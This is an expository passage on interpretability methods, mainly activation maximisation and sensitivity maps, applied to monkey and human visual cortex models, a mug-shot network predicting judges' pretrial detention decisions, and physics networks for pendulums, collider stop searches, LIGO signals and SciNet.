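Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, did this for macaque V1 and V4. They used recordings of 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two monkeys for each area, and trained a model of each neuron, which they call a digital twin. They kept a neuron only if its model's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with its average responses to new images. This left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, so their conclusions about V4 leave out nearly half of the neurons recorded there.

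They then used the models to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs. A monkey saw at most about 20,000 images in a day, so showing it all 1.2 million would have taken about 60 days. Some neurons were sparse, meaning they responded to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Most, 315 in V1 and 168 in V4, were non-sparse. These tended to fire steadily even when the screen was grey, and images could raise or lower their firing rate. There is no sharp boundary between the two groups, and the researchers chose the dividing line for convenience.

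For each non-sparse neuron, they synthesised the most and least exciting inputs at the same contrast, and picked out the most and least exciting photographs. In V4 they kept the synthesised images close to realistic ones with the same constraint that MACO uses. The most exciting inputs in V1 were edges and stripes, as textbooks describe for macaques, so the more complex patterns that Walker and colleagues found in mice don't seem to carry over to monkeys. In V4, the most exciting inputs contained curved outlines, textures and combinations of colours, and some resembled eyes or branches.

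The least exciting inputs had just as much structure, which the standard models do not predict. In the weighted-sum model, the least exciting input is $-w$, the preferred pattern with light and dark swapped. In the energy model, every image that contains neither filter gives a response of zero, so the images with the weakest responses have nothing in common. Karantzas and colleagues got both results when they simulated these models. The real neurons' least exciting inputs differed from their preferred patterns in stripe direction, stripe spacing and texture, and the photographs that excited a neuron least resembled one another. The team calls this dual-feature selectivity, meaning that one feature raises a neuron's activity and a different feature lowers it.

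### What the monkey recordings confirmed

Earlier experiments had confirmed that images synthesised to excite a neuron work in living animals, but researchers had hardly tested images meant to suppress one. Karantzas and colleagues therefore tested the models' predictions on photographs that the monkeys had already seen and the models had not, without showing the monkeys the synthesised images. There were 75 photographs for V1, and 75 for V4 in both colour and grey. For each neuron, the team picked the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses and checked the neuron's recorded responses. In non-sparse neurons, the photograph with the highest prediction had usually produced a strong response, and the one with the lowest a response below the grey-screen level. In sparse neurons, the models could identify the strongest image but not the weakest, because most images left these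 neurons near their resting rate.

That is evidence of suppression, but it comes from a small set of photographs with milder effects than the synthesised images should have. For the synthesised images, the team relied on a second model of each neuron, which also predicted extreme responses. The second model was trained on the same kind of recordings, so it could share some of the first one's errors. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* raised a related concern about *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, another study that used image synthesis. They judged its evidence generally solid but asked for more controls, including some to test how far the results depend on modelling choices.

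Another part of the claim is supported only by model predictions. Karantzas and colleagues measured how much each image resembled a V4 neuron's strongest and weakest images, using a separate model of how similar pictures look to people. For non-sparse neurons, these two measurements explained an average of 23% of the variance in the predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced both extremes. The models also predict that images which excite one neuron often suppress others, even in a different monkey.

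Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *A tale of two tails*. They found that neurons in the primate visual cortex have "two-tailed" responses to natural images, with preferred images at one end and anti-preferred images at the other. Neither they nor Karantzas and colleagues found a clear rule relating a neuron's two extremes. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* (2025) did find one in V4, where the exciting and suppressing features tend to involve opposite directions of motion. The findings are compatible, because Karantzas and colleagues used still pictures, which can't reveal a preference for a direction of motion.

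Researchers could now settle the main uncertainty by presenting each neuron's least exciting input and checking whether the neuron's firing falls below its grey-screen rate, and falls further than it does for a randomly chosen picture.

### Images for voxels in the human brain

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so Khosla and Wehbe used brain scans. A scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes that were 1.8 millimetres wide in this data set and each contained many neurons, and measures a signal related to blood flow in each one. Khosla and Wehbe studied four regions associated with faces, bodies, written words and places. For each region, they trained a network from scratch to predict brain responses, using scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The predictions reached about 65% of the highest accuracy possible given the noise in the scans.

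They then synthesised most exciting inputs for individual voxels without any prior. The search produced face-like arrangements of large and small circles for the face region, long curved shapes for the body region, letter-like strokes for the word region, and window-like rectangular patterns for the place region.

Leaving out the prior made the images harder to recognise, but it avoided a known bias. In an earlier study, many of the best images that a generator produced for the face region showed dogs. Khosla and Wehbe suggest that this happened because ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 120 breeds of dog and no category for people. A generator trained on it would tend to turn a face-like pattern into a dog.

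They also trained new networks for the face and body regions without any photographs of people. To see what the modelled voxels responded to, they compared the area of a photograph that activated a voxel, $A$, with the area that people had labelled as a given object, $B$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The score, intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Heads were the best match for the face region, with a median score of about 0.13. Two areas of equal size with that score would share only a little over a fifth of their pixels. When the training data included no photographs of people, the median fell to about 0.08, but heads were still the best match for 1,935 voxels, compared with 2,192 before.

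Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the face region responds to general visual patterns that are typical of faces but also occur elsewhere. This claim is more specific than "the region responds to faces". They acknowledge the limitation that, although the networks were never shown a face, the people whose scans were used to train them had seen faces all their lives.

The networks predicted responses to new photographs, and their estimates of which voxels in the body and word regions favour faces agreed with a separate scanning experiment. None of the published tests involved showing the synthesised images to people in a scanner. The nearest thing to a direct test is a match with other researchers' earlier scans, which found that concentric rings strongly activate the face region. When the network was trained without images of people, the inputs it predicted would excite that region most were concentric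 circles.

Finally, they trained a network on 28,910 voxels from the whole ventral visual cortex, the part of the brain most involved in recognising things. Their list contained thousands of concepts, but apart from a few units that matched sky or windows, they found selectivity only for heads, text, skin and food. They propose that scientists may already know all the major categories. However, a voxel averages over many neurons, so they could easily have missed a category that only scattered cells respond to.

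### Why the direct test matters

Activation maximisation suits the study of visual neurons unusually well. It produces a picture, which a scientist can look at and describe, at least roughly. The modelled unit corresponds to a particular cell that scientists have already recorded, whereas a unit deep inside a weather network has no counterpart in the atmosphere. Testing the picture on the cell is also quick, and uses the same kind of measurement that produced the training data.

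The test matters most because it covers responses beyond natural levels, where networks are least trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network's prototypes can be meaningless if it behaves differently at those levels than it does on photographs. Walker and colleagues shared this worry, saying that nobody could know in advance whether images synthesised in a model would work in the brain. In most neurons, the synthesised images evoked stronger responses than the photographs did, which would not be expected if the network had predicted responses that the neurons do not have.

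The voxel study had only two of these advantages. Its results are pictures, and each modelled unit corresponds to a piece of brain. But without scans of people looking at the synthesised images, nobody knows how strongly those images would activate that piece of brain.

### Whether a strong response reveals a function

A strong response to an artificial picture need not reveal what a neuron does for the animal. In the monkey experiments, the images made neurons fire above any level that occurred naturally, so the brain may never otherwise have to interpret such activity. Strong responses to ordinary pictures can be puzzling too. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

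One reply is that neuroscientists have long treated such images as hypotheses about what a neuron encodes. The centipede, truck and bridge may share a smaller feature that people overlook because they see whole objects, and a synthesised image could help to isolate it. In the mouse experiment, the synthesised images also resembled patches of ordinary photographs, so they were not just curiosities like the hairspray. The textbook claim about Gabors was also about what excites a neuron most, so an image that excites the neuron more than a Gabor does is evidence against that claim, whatever the neuron's function.

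A model also describes how a neuron responds to images other than the one that excites it most. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) distinguish a neuron's selectivity, the features that evoke its strongest response, from its invariance, the changes to those features that keep the response high. A neuron that responds to an edge only in one exact place can have the same most exciting input as a neuron that responds to that edge anywhere nearby. Researchers can look for such differences in the model and then test them in the animal.

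These replies justify using the images to study what a neuron responds to, but its function also depends on what the rest of the brain does with the response. Karantzas and colleagues suggest one possible benefit of dual-feature selectivity, based on the information that a response $r$ carries about an image $x$:

$$I(x; r) = H(r) - H(r \mid x).$$

$H(r)$ measures how varied the responses are, and $H(r \mid x)$ measures how much they vary when the image stays the same. A noiseless neuron that fires for one image in a hundred and is otherwise silent conveys about 0.08 bits per image. If it instead uses a low, a medium and a high rate equally often, it conveys about 1.58 bits. But the extra firing takes energy, and the argument doesn't show that other neurons use the available information.

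The same gap appears in the voxel study. Khosla and Wehbe used the predicted activity of each region to identify 20 people from photographs. Accuracy was 85% using predictions for the face region and 79–80% using those for the other regions. This fits the idea that the face region helps people recognise one another, but as Hu and colleagues point out, the brain does not always use the information that an analyst can recover from a region. To test whether it does here, researchers would have to change the region's activity and see whether recognition gets worse.

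Another approach starts from a neuron's connections. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the same wiring as 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, without using any recordings of neurons. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The team trained 50 such networks, and the median prediction of the ten that detected motion best correctly showed whether cells respond more to light turning on or off for all 32 cell types where this was known. Because the network's units are connected like the fly's cells, researchers can study how each one contributes to detecting motion, which they can't do with a network fitted only to responses. But the method needs a detailed wiring diagram and a good guess about the task,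 and neuroscientists don't yet have such a diagram for an area like V4.

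## Judges and defendants' faces, where people named what a model had found

The neuroscientists described their synthesised images themselves, so their descriptions may partly reflect what they expected to find. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) had outsiders describe the images instead. They studied how American judges decide whom to jail before trial, and wanted a repeatable way to turn a network's predictions into a hypothesis that people can state and test.

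A judge usually decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected public records of arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to early 2020. After filtering, they had 51,751 cases, each with the charge, the defendant's prior record, the outcome of the hearing and a mug shot. About 23% of the defendants stayed in jail.

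### What a network could predict from the face

They built one model from the charge, prior record, age and gender, and trained a network on the pixels of the mug shot alone. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen detained defendant has a higher predicted risk of detention than a randomly chosen released one, so guessing scores 0.5. The two models combined scored 0.780 and the face network alone scored 0.625. Measured from the level of guessing, the face network therefore achieved

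$$\frac{0.625 - 0.5}{0.780 - 0.5} \approx 45\%$$

of the combined performance. If variance explained is the measure instead, the share is about 27%. Both figures are shares of the predictable part of the decisions, which is small, and the face explains only about 3% of their total variance. They also include information that the other model has, since a photograph usually shows a person's gender and rough age.

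Defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions still went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

The network might only have rediscovered known prejudices. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan paid people to rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists have linked to how people judge faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also showed people pairs of mug shots, matched for gender, race and age, and asked which defendant the judge had detained; 51.4% of the answers were right. These ratings and guesses, together with gender, age and race, explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained almost 20%.

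Controlling for these factors left most of the network's power to predict actual decisions intact. A prediction 10 percentage points higher went with a detention rate 7.0 points higher without controls and 6.2 points higher with all of them. But the controls did not include the charge or the prior record, so this comparison doesn't show how much the face would predict among defendants with the same charge and record.

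### Why a heat map was not enough

Ludwig and Mullainathan tried a saliency map on a network that predicts age from faces, because people already know what ageing looks like. The map highlighted almost the whole face, since age affects almost all of it. They did not report the same test for detention, but a map should also highlight most of the face for any other trait that is spread across it.

A more selective map still wouldn't show how a feature has to change. If a map for a cat detector highlights the whiskers, it doesn't show whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the animal look more like a dog. The gradient does contain a direction for each pixel, brighter or darker, but people can't turn thousands of these into a statement about a face.

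### Pairs of faces from a generator

People find it easier to compare examples, but real photographs differ in too many ways. Suppose 100 yes-or-no features describe a face, each present in half of all faces, and judges react to only one. A detained and a released defendant will differ in that feature and, by chance, in about half of the other 99. Someone who compares the two photographs will have about 50 possible explanations.

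Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained a generator on the mug shots and searched its codes, as in activation maximisation with a generator as the prior. From a random starting face, they followed the detention network's gradient towards higher or lower predicted risk, which they call morphing. Ordinary activation maximisation keeps only the final image, but morphing gives a pair of faces that should differ only in what affects the prediction. In one published pair, the predicted risks are 13% and 41%. When they used the gradient to change the pixels directly, without a generator, the result no longer looked like a face. Morphing works only if similar codes produce faces that look similar to people. Like other searches with a generator, it can reveal only features that the generator can produce.

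They first tested the procedure on age. Viewers who did not know the hidden difference picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

### The features that people named

Fifty-four people each looked at 50 pairs of faces and guessed which face had the higher predicted risk of detention. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess and learned the right answer after each pair. Their accuracy began close to chance but reached 67% after 30 pairs. Ludwig and Mullainathan then asked them to describe the difference, and three assistants who did not know the findings sorted the answers into categories. Nearly 40% of the viewers mentioned how well-groomed the person looked, using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy".

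Another 343 people then rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Defendants with higher ratings had lower predicted risks, so the feature the viewers had named was related to the network's output.

To find another feature, the researchers needed pairs of faces that did not differ in grooming. They matched each detained defendant with a released one who had the same grooming score and skin tone, and trained a new network on these cases. Grooming could not predict detention in the matched data, so using it would not have improved the network's predictions. The researchers chose this method over removing the grooming direction from each step of the search because they had no ratings for the synthetic faces, and a network's estimates of grooming contain errors that build up over hundreds of steps. A further 52 people looked at pairs made with the new network, and about 22%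 of their comments described a fuller or heavier face. Independent raters scored this feature too.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the network's predictions explained | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Variation in actual decisions explained | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Fall in detention rate from the bottom to the top quarter of ratings | 5.5 points | 7 points |

The two features together explain 6% of the variation in the network's predictions, and 27% when combined with everything already known. Nearly three quarters of the variation remains unexplained, though some of it may be error unrelated to judges. The procedure could continue for more rounds, but Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped at two.

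The evidence for grooming is weaker than the table suggests. With controls for the known features and for heavy-facedness, its association with actual decisions falls by half and is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Heavy-facedness keeps nearly all of its association. Part of the trouble may be that people disagree about grooming, since two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. Averaging the roughly 11 ratings per photograph raises the reliability, by a standard formula, to

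$$\frac{11 \times 0.14}{1 + 10 \times 0.14} \approx 0.64.$$

The remaining noise would make any real association look smaller than it is.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also guarded against fitting their analysis to their data by setting aside 19,009 cases, which they did not touch until the journal had accepted the paper. The main findings were similar in these cases, which included arrests from a later period. However, all the cases came from the same county, and the two economists say that further rounds should ideally use data from elsewhere.

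### What experienced staff already knew

The researchers asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, because a feature that is new to researchers may be familiar in court. The staff talked about prior records and about judges who misunderstand the law or fail to appreciate defendants' social circumstances. The only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. After looking at pairs of mug shots, a few brought up grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

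Yet the staff predicted decisions from the photographs about as well as the network did. On the 360 faces in this test, their guesses explained 1.65% of the variance in decisions and the network's predictions explained 1.66%. Together they explained 3.38%, slightly more than the sum of the two. If the staff and the network had relied on the same features, the combined figure would have been lower. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the network found something the staff did not know and that the staff noticed things in a face that the network missed.

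### Judges' behaviour and defendants' behaviour

The network predicts what happens to defendants at a hearing. Ludwig and Mullainathan reject any claim that a face reveals what a defendant will do, and compare that idea to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from skull shape.

In the study's data, released defendants with a higher predicted chance of detention were also rearrested more often. This doesn't establish that facial features predict offending, because an arrest is a decision by the police, who may react to the same features as judges do. It is also unknown what the detained defendants would have done if released.

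They therefore calculated whether risk could explain the judges' use of the face. A rise of 1 point in estimated rearrest risk went with a rise of 0.61 points in the detention rate, while a rise of 1 point in the face network's prediction went with a rise of 0.70. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, each point of prediction would have to stand for

$$\frac{0.70}{0.61} \approx 1.14$$

points of risk. Among released defendants, it stood for only 0.61. To bring the average for all defendants up to 1.14, it would have to stand for about 2.9 points among those detained. That would imply a gap in rearrest risk of 59 points between the top and bottom quarters of predictions, whereas the gap between people arrested for felonies and for lesser crimes was 7.8.

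Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges are making a mistake. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that faces predict decisions, because judges also hear from police, lawyers and sometimes relatives, and may learn about risks that the researchers' estimate leaves out.

The outcome also depends partly on whether a defendant can pay bail. The study counts defendants as released if the judge let them go without payment, or if they paid cash bail within three days of arrest. If a judge sets the same bail for two people and only one can pay, that person counts as released and the other as detained. The network may therefore have learned signs of poverty as well as signs that influence judges. The two named features remained associated with decisions after controlling for how poor a defendant looked to raters, but raters can't reliably judge from a photograph whether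 someone can raise bail in three days.

### Several changes, shared ideas and causes

A generator may change several features at once. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the pairs in the second round sometimes still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age. Ratings of real photographs are a good safeguard against features that the generator invented, since it didn't make those photographs, but they do little to rule out features that merely accompany the one that matters. Suppose judges react to tired eyes, and tired defendants also tend to be less well-groomed. The generator would probably change both, as the Gaussian prior did with correlated inputs, and both would be associated with detention in the ratings of real photographs.

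The viewers may also have projected their own ideas onto the faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the Rorschach test problem, after the inkblot test, and so did not name the features themselves. They also checked whether agreement depended on seeing the same pairs. When one viewer had named grooming, viewers who had seen mostly different pairs named it 31% of the time, compared with 35% for viewers in general. Agreement could still come from a widely shared stereotype. Stronger evidence against projection is that separate ratings of real faces were related to both the network's predictions and the actual decisions.

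Neither check shows that grooming or a heavy face causes a decision. Both features were still associated with decisions after controlling for drug arrests and for signs of mental illness in the photographs. Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment in which people played the judge. The researchers randomly morphed synthetic mug shots towards better or worse grooming, or a fuller or thinner face, and attached a random charge and record to each. Participants more often chose to detain people who looked less well-groomed or had thinner faces. The grooming effect was as large as that of moving a defendant by 4 percentile points in predicted rearrest risk, and the face-shape effect was as large as that of moving a defendant by 6.

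Random assignment rules out the defendants' records and behaviour as explanations for this result. But the participants were not judges, and the generator may again have altered related features along with the intended one. A field experiment would be more convincing. Some courts show defendants on a screen, so researchers could vary the screen's size. They could also help some defendants to groom before a hearing, which would test the hypothesis without using the network or the generator.

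### Whether the names create an illusion of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who trust AI tools to overcome their own limits may come to overestimate how well they understand something, which is called an illusion of explanatory depth. A simple name for what a model has found makes this mistake easy. Someone who hears that judges jail scruffy people with thin faces may feel that they understand the decisions, although the two features account for about 0.6% of the variance in them. Ludwig and Mullainathan guard against this by publishing that figure and reporting how much of the network's signal remains unexplained.

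Ludwig and Mullainathan's safeguards do less against what Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit their tools. This search could find only features that are visible in a mug shot, that the generator can draw and that people can name. It could not have produced the hypothesis that judges misunderstand the law, which was one of the first explanations the legal staff gave. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the procedure can't produce a wholly new concept, as gravity once was. They also say that an algorithm could have discovered the known effect of football losses on judges only if someone had combined court records with news reports.

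There is also an illusion of objectivity, the belief that a tool has no point of view or represents every point of view. Using many outsiders makes the result less dependent on one research team, but outsiders have points of view too. Their ratings of grooming were correlated with skin tone, so the ratings may partly reflect how people see defendants of different races. That can't fully explain why grooming was related to the network's predictions, because the relation hardly changed after controlling for race and skin tone.

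Messeri and Crockett argue that better technology alone can't remove such illusions, because they arise from how scientists decide whom and what to trust. The study fits this view, since its best protections came from giving people separate jobs. Some named the features, others rated them, and practitioners said what they already knew. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that language models might eventually name the features. That would make the procedure cheaper, but a model trained on human writing could repeat common stereotypes about faces, so independent ratings of real photographs would matter even more.

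## Collider events and physical laws, where the learned quantity has no picture

People could name grooming as a feature because the generator drew faces they could compare. Many quantities in physics can't be drawn. Energy, for instance, has no typical example, because a pendulum moving fast at the bottom of its swing can have the same energy as a motionless one high up. A network trained on physical systems may still contain a unit that computes energy, and both sensitivity analysis and activation maximisation will return an answer for it.

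### A unit that has learned energy

Suppose a hidden unit has learned the energy of a frictionless pendulum from its angle $\theta$ and its speed $v$. In suitable units,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + 1 - \cos\theta.$$

The angle is zero when the pendulum hangs straight down. The first term is the kinetic energy and the rest is the potential energy. If the speed is at most 2 in either direction, activation maximisation returns the pendulum upright at top speed, where $E = 2 + 2 = 4$. This state has the most energy, but physicists care about energy mainly because it stays constant while the pendulum swings, which can't be seen from a single state.

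Sensitivity analysis gives the slopes $\sin\theta$ for the angle and $v$ for the speed. The unit might compute $E^2$ instead of $E$, or some other increasing function $g(E)$. By the chain rule, its slopes are then

$$g'(E)\,\sin\theta \quad\text{and}\quad g'(E)\,v.$$

The common factor cancels when the analyst divides one slope by the other, so the ratio is $\sin\theta / v$ for every such function. The table gives this ratio for four possible units when the pendulum is horizontal, at two speeds:

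| Unit computes | Ratio at $v = 1$ | Ratio at $v = 2$ | Constant during a swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |
| $E^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |
| $v^2 - \cos\theta$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | No |
| $\theta + v$ | 1 | 1 | No |

For angles between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, all four units have the upright pendulum at $v = 2$ as a prototype, so activation maximisation can't distinguish them. A sensitivity map at $v = 1$ can't distinguish $E$ from $\theta + v$ either, but a second map at $v = 2$ can. With ratios from many states, the analyst can trace the curves along which the unit's output is constant, which identify the quantity up to rescaling. The analyst has to keep the signs of the slopes, because the squared scores would be the same for $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \cos\theta$, which is not the energy.

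The slopes can even reveal conservation, if the analyst also knows how the pendulum moves. Its angle changes at the rate $v$ and its speed at the rate $-\sin\theta$, so the unit's output changes at the rate

$$\sin\theta \cdot v + v \cdot (-\sin\theta) = 0.$$

For $v^2 - \cos\theta$, the same sum is $-v\sin\theta$, which is usually not zero. But nothing in a sensitivity map points to this calculation, and researchers are most likely to think of it if they already suspect that something is conserved. The example also simplifies the problem by assuming that one unit computes the whole energy, when networks often spread a concept over many units.

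### Histograms of artificial collisions

Particle physicists have tried activation maximisation on data of this kind. In *Opening the black box of neural nets*, Roxlo and Reece (2018) trained networks to distinguish simulated collisions that produce stops from others that produce mainly ordinary top quarks. Stops are hypothetical partners of the top quark in supersymmetry, a proposed extension of particle physics.

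In both cases, the detector records two leptons (here electrons or muons) and several jets, which are sprays of particles. Some momentum is missing because invisible particles carry it away. Top quarks produce neutrinos, and stops also produce neutralinos, another type of hypothetical particle. The networks received 19 numbers for each collision, such as momenta and angles.

A single prototype would be only a row of 19 numbers, so Roxlo and Reece made thousands and plotted their distribution in histograms of two or three inputs at a time. They made each prototype by starting from random inputs and following the gradient until a unit's output passed a chosen threshold.

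Suppose a unit computes $x + y$ and the threshold is 1. A search that starts at (−0.5, 0.3) moves diagonally and stops at (0.1, 0.9), on the line $x + y = 1$. A search that starts at (0.8, 0.7) doesn't move, because it is already past the threshold. A histogram of the end points therefore has a dense ridge along the line, scattered points beyond it and nothing below it. Roxlo and Reece saw this pattern in a small test network trained to recognise the sign of a product. The edge is sharp because searches stop at the threshold. The unit's output rises smoothly there, so each histogram shows only one contour of the output. An input that the unit ignores keeps the random spread of its starting values.

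Roxlo and Reece deliberately designed the method to use no data after training. In real events that strongly activate a unit, some inputs are high only because they are correlated with the ones that matter. A search without data avoids this problem, as the simple penalty did for linear models.

The 19 inputs form 171 possible pairs, too many to study one by one. To choose among them, Roxlo and Reece used a form of sensitivity analysis with finite changes. They replaced one input of an event with a value from the data and measured how much the unit's output changed on average.

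### Heavy, compressed and stealthy stops

In the easiest case, the stop has a mass of 750 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses) and the neutralino just 1 GeV. Physicists already had a good variable for this case. It starts from the transverse mass of a lepton and an invisible particle,

$$m_T^2 = 2\,p_\ell\,p_\nu\,(1 - \cos\Delta\phi),$$

where $p_\ell$ and $p_\nu$ are their momenta at right angles to the beam and $\Delta\phi$ is the angle between them. If both come from the same W boson, $m_T$ can't exceed the W's mass. But each collision has at least two invisible particles, and the detector reveals only their combined momentum. Physicists therefore consider every way of splitting the missing momentum in two, take the larger $m_T$ for each split, and keep the smallest result. This is the "stransverse mass", $m_{T2}$. A value above the W's mass suggests that something besides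 neutrinos escaped.

Like energy, $m_{T2}$ is a relation between several numbers, and no typical event displays it. Roxlo and Reece found a unit in the second layer whose relation to $m_{T2}$ scored 0.31 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent). The unit was sensitive to five inputs: the missing momentum, and the momentum and angle of each lepton. The histograms showed that the unit responded to large missing momentum and energetic leptons pointing away from that momentum.

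The formula for $m_T$ shows why this works. If a lepton and an invisible particle each have a momentum of 60 GeV, $m_T$ is 120 GeV when they point in opposite directions but only 60 GeV when they are 60 degrees apart. Roxlo and Reece concluded that this simple condition captures much of the power of $m_{T2}$. As a check, they built a weighted sum of the five inputs, which reproduced the unit's output fairly well. The whole network did slightly better than a cut on $m_{T2}$, with an expected significance of about 1.7 standard deviations against 1.6. The histograms gave the physicists a useful approximation to $m_{T2}$, but someone who had never heard of that variable could not have read its definition from them.

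In the compressed case, with masses of 350 and 200 GeV, the decay leaves only about 65 GeV for the particles' motion. Little momentum goes missing unless the pair of stops recoils from an energetic jet. In the histograms, an important unit again responded to leptons pointing away from the missing momentum, but their direction mattered less when the missing momentum was very large. Roxlo and Reece suspected that such events contained a recoil jet, which would push the decay products closer together. They found that the simulated events the network rated most like stops did tend to have more energetic recoil jets, although the network seemed to select mostly on the missing momentum. Other patterns in the histograms had no clear physical meaning.

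The stealth case, with masses of 185 and 5 GeV, was the hardest because the stops decay almost exactly like top quarks. Even among the events the network rated most like stops, background events outnumbered stop events by almost four to one. One known difference is that stops have no spin, which changes how the directions of the two leptons are related, so the leptons tend to be further apart around the beam.

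The first histogram seemed to contradict this, because the network accepted leptons at small but equal angles from the missing momentum. However, the network received the size of each angle separately from its sign, which records whether the lepton lies clockwise or anticlockwise. A second histogram showed that the signs were usually opposite. The leptons were therefore on opposite sides of the detector, as expected. They were also about equally far from the direction of the missing momentum, which Roxlo and Reece had not expected. When Roxlo and Reece looked at the simulated events directly, they found that stops were relatively most common where the leptons were far apart and both well away from that direction.

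People can state this claim, and it passed a check that did not use the network. The discovery is still modest, because the pattern was already implicit in the theory used to simulate the events and nobody has observed a stop. This may be why Gambhir and colleagues could later write that explaining models had not yet revealed anything new in the field.

The same histograms contained a bright cluster where both leptons were on the same side, at right angles to the missing momentum. Stops were not especially common there in the simulation. Roxlo and Reece could not say whether the network was using a subtler correlation.

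They admit that interpreting the histograms can be "more an art than a science at times". A search that ignores the data can reach combinations of momenta and angles that no collision could produce, where a network's behaviour is unpredictable. They suggest using a generator to keep the search among plausible events. This would probably remove some of the puzzling clusters, but the physicists would have to work out which patterns came from the generator.

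### A gravitational wave can be drawn

The problem is easier when the input is a signal that people can plot. Gravitational waves are ripples in space that reach Earth from events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO observatory measures them with two detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Safarzadeh, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting a Machine Learning Model for Detecting Gravitational Waves*, studied four networks that search LIGO's recordings for mergers. Each network has one branch per detector and was trained on 1.1 million simulated waves mixed with real detector noise.

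Activation maximisation started from random noise. Units in the first layer responded most to single spikes, and those in deeper layers to longer, more complex signals. For the last layer, the Hanford input became a clean wave with a clear merger, much like the simulated training examples. The Livingston input was noisier and lasted longer.

They also computed sensitivity maps. The input has 4,096 time steps, and for each one the network gives a probability that a wave is present and the merger has not yet happened. A full map therefore has 4,096 × 4,096 slopes. When the recording contained only noise, each output depended mainly on the input at the same moment. The output at the moment of a real merger depended on the whole recording. In the Hanford branch, outputs at all times also depended on the input when the merger happened. When the researchers shifted the recording in time, these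 patterns moved with the merger.

This is reassuring evidence that the networks respond to the wave itself rather than to some quirk of the recordings, but weaker evidence that they have learned anything about black holes. The training labels switch from 1 to 0 at the merger, so any network that does the task well has to locate that moment. The prototype is also a single wave, so it can't show how the wave's shape depends on the masses and spins of the black holes.

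The most useful results were about the networks. The maps had blank corners because the design prevented outputs near one end of the recording from depending on inputs near the other end. Engineers could remove this limit. The Hanford branch also seemed to respond to the merger itself, and the Livingston branch to longer patterns. Safarzadeh and colleagues suggest that differences in the detectors' noise may be part of the reason, but they did not test this.

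### A network with a narrow middle

Instead of searching a finished network for an abstract quantity, researchers can design the network so that they know where to look. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built such a network and named it SciNet. Its first part, the encoder, compresses the observations $o$ into a few numbers $r$. Its second part, the decoder, receives only those numbers and a question $q$, and has to produce the answer $a$:

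$$r = \mathrm{enc}(o), \qquad a = \mathrm{dec}(r, q).$$

Everything the network uses from the observations has to pass through this bottleneck. In most of the experiments, training also favoured numbers that vary independently of one another and penalised unnecessary ones.

In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum, which gradually loses energy, and had to predict its position at another time. After training, one of the three bottleneck units varied almost linearly with the strength of the damping, and another with the spring constant, which sets how fast the pendulum swings. The third hardly varied, so two numbers were enough to describe the pendulum.

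Another test of SciNet used a collision that conserves angular momentum, in which a free particle hits a particle attached to a rotating rod. SciNet received observations of both particles before the collision and, as its question, where the free particle went afterwards. It then had to predict the motion of the particle on the rod. Its single bottleneck unit stored the total angular momentum, which is what a physicist would use. Activation maximisation on this unit would have returned a pair of fast-moving particles, as uninformative as the upright pendulum. The researchers identified the quantity by plotting the unit's value against the angular momentum in many collisions.

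For the solar system, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. The data were simulated weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime. The bottleneck had two units, and the researchers allowed each to change only by a fixed amount per week. Mars's direction from Earth can't follow such a rule, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. The angles of Earth and Mars measured from the Sun do follow it if both orbits are circles, advancing about 6.9 and 3.7 degrees a week. SciNet stored combinations of these two angles, although it had never received an angle measured from the Sun.

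Iten and colleagues compare this with Copernicus's conclusion that the planets circle the Sun. The comparison is fair for the variables, but the researchers supplied the rule that led to them. They also simulated circular orbits, which made the rule exactly true. Real orbits are ellipses, on which the angles don't advance evenly, so the rule would hold only approximately.

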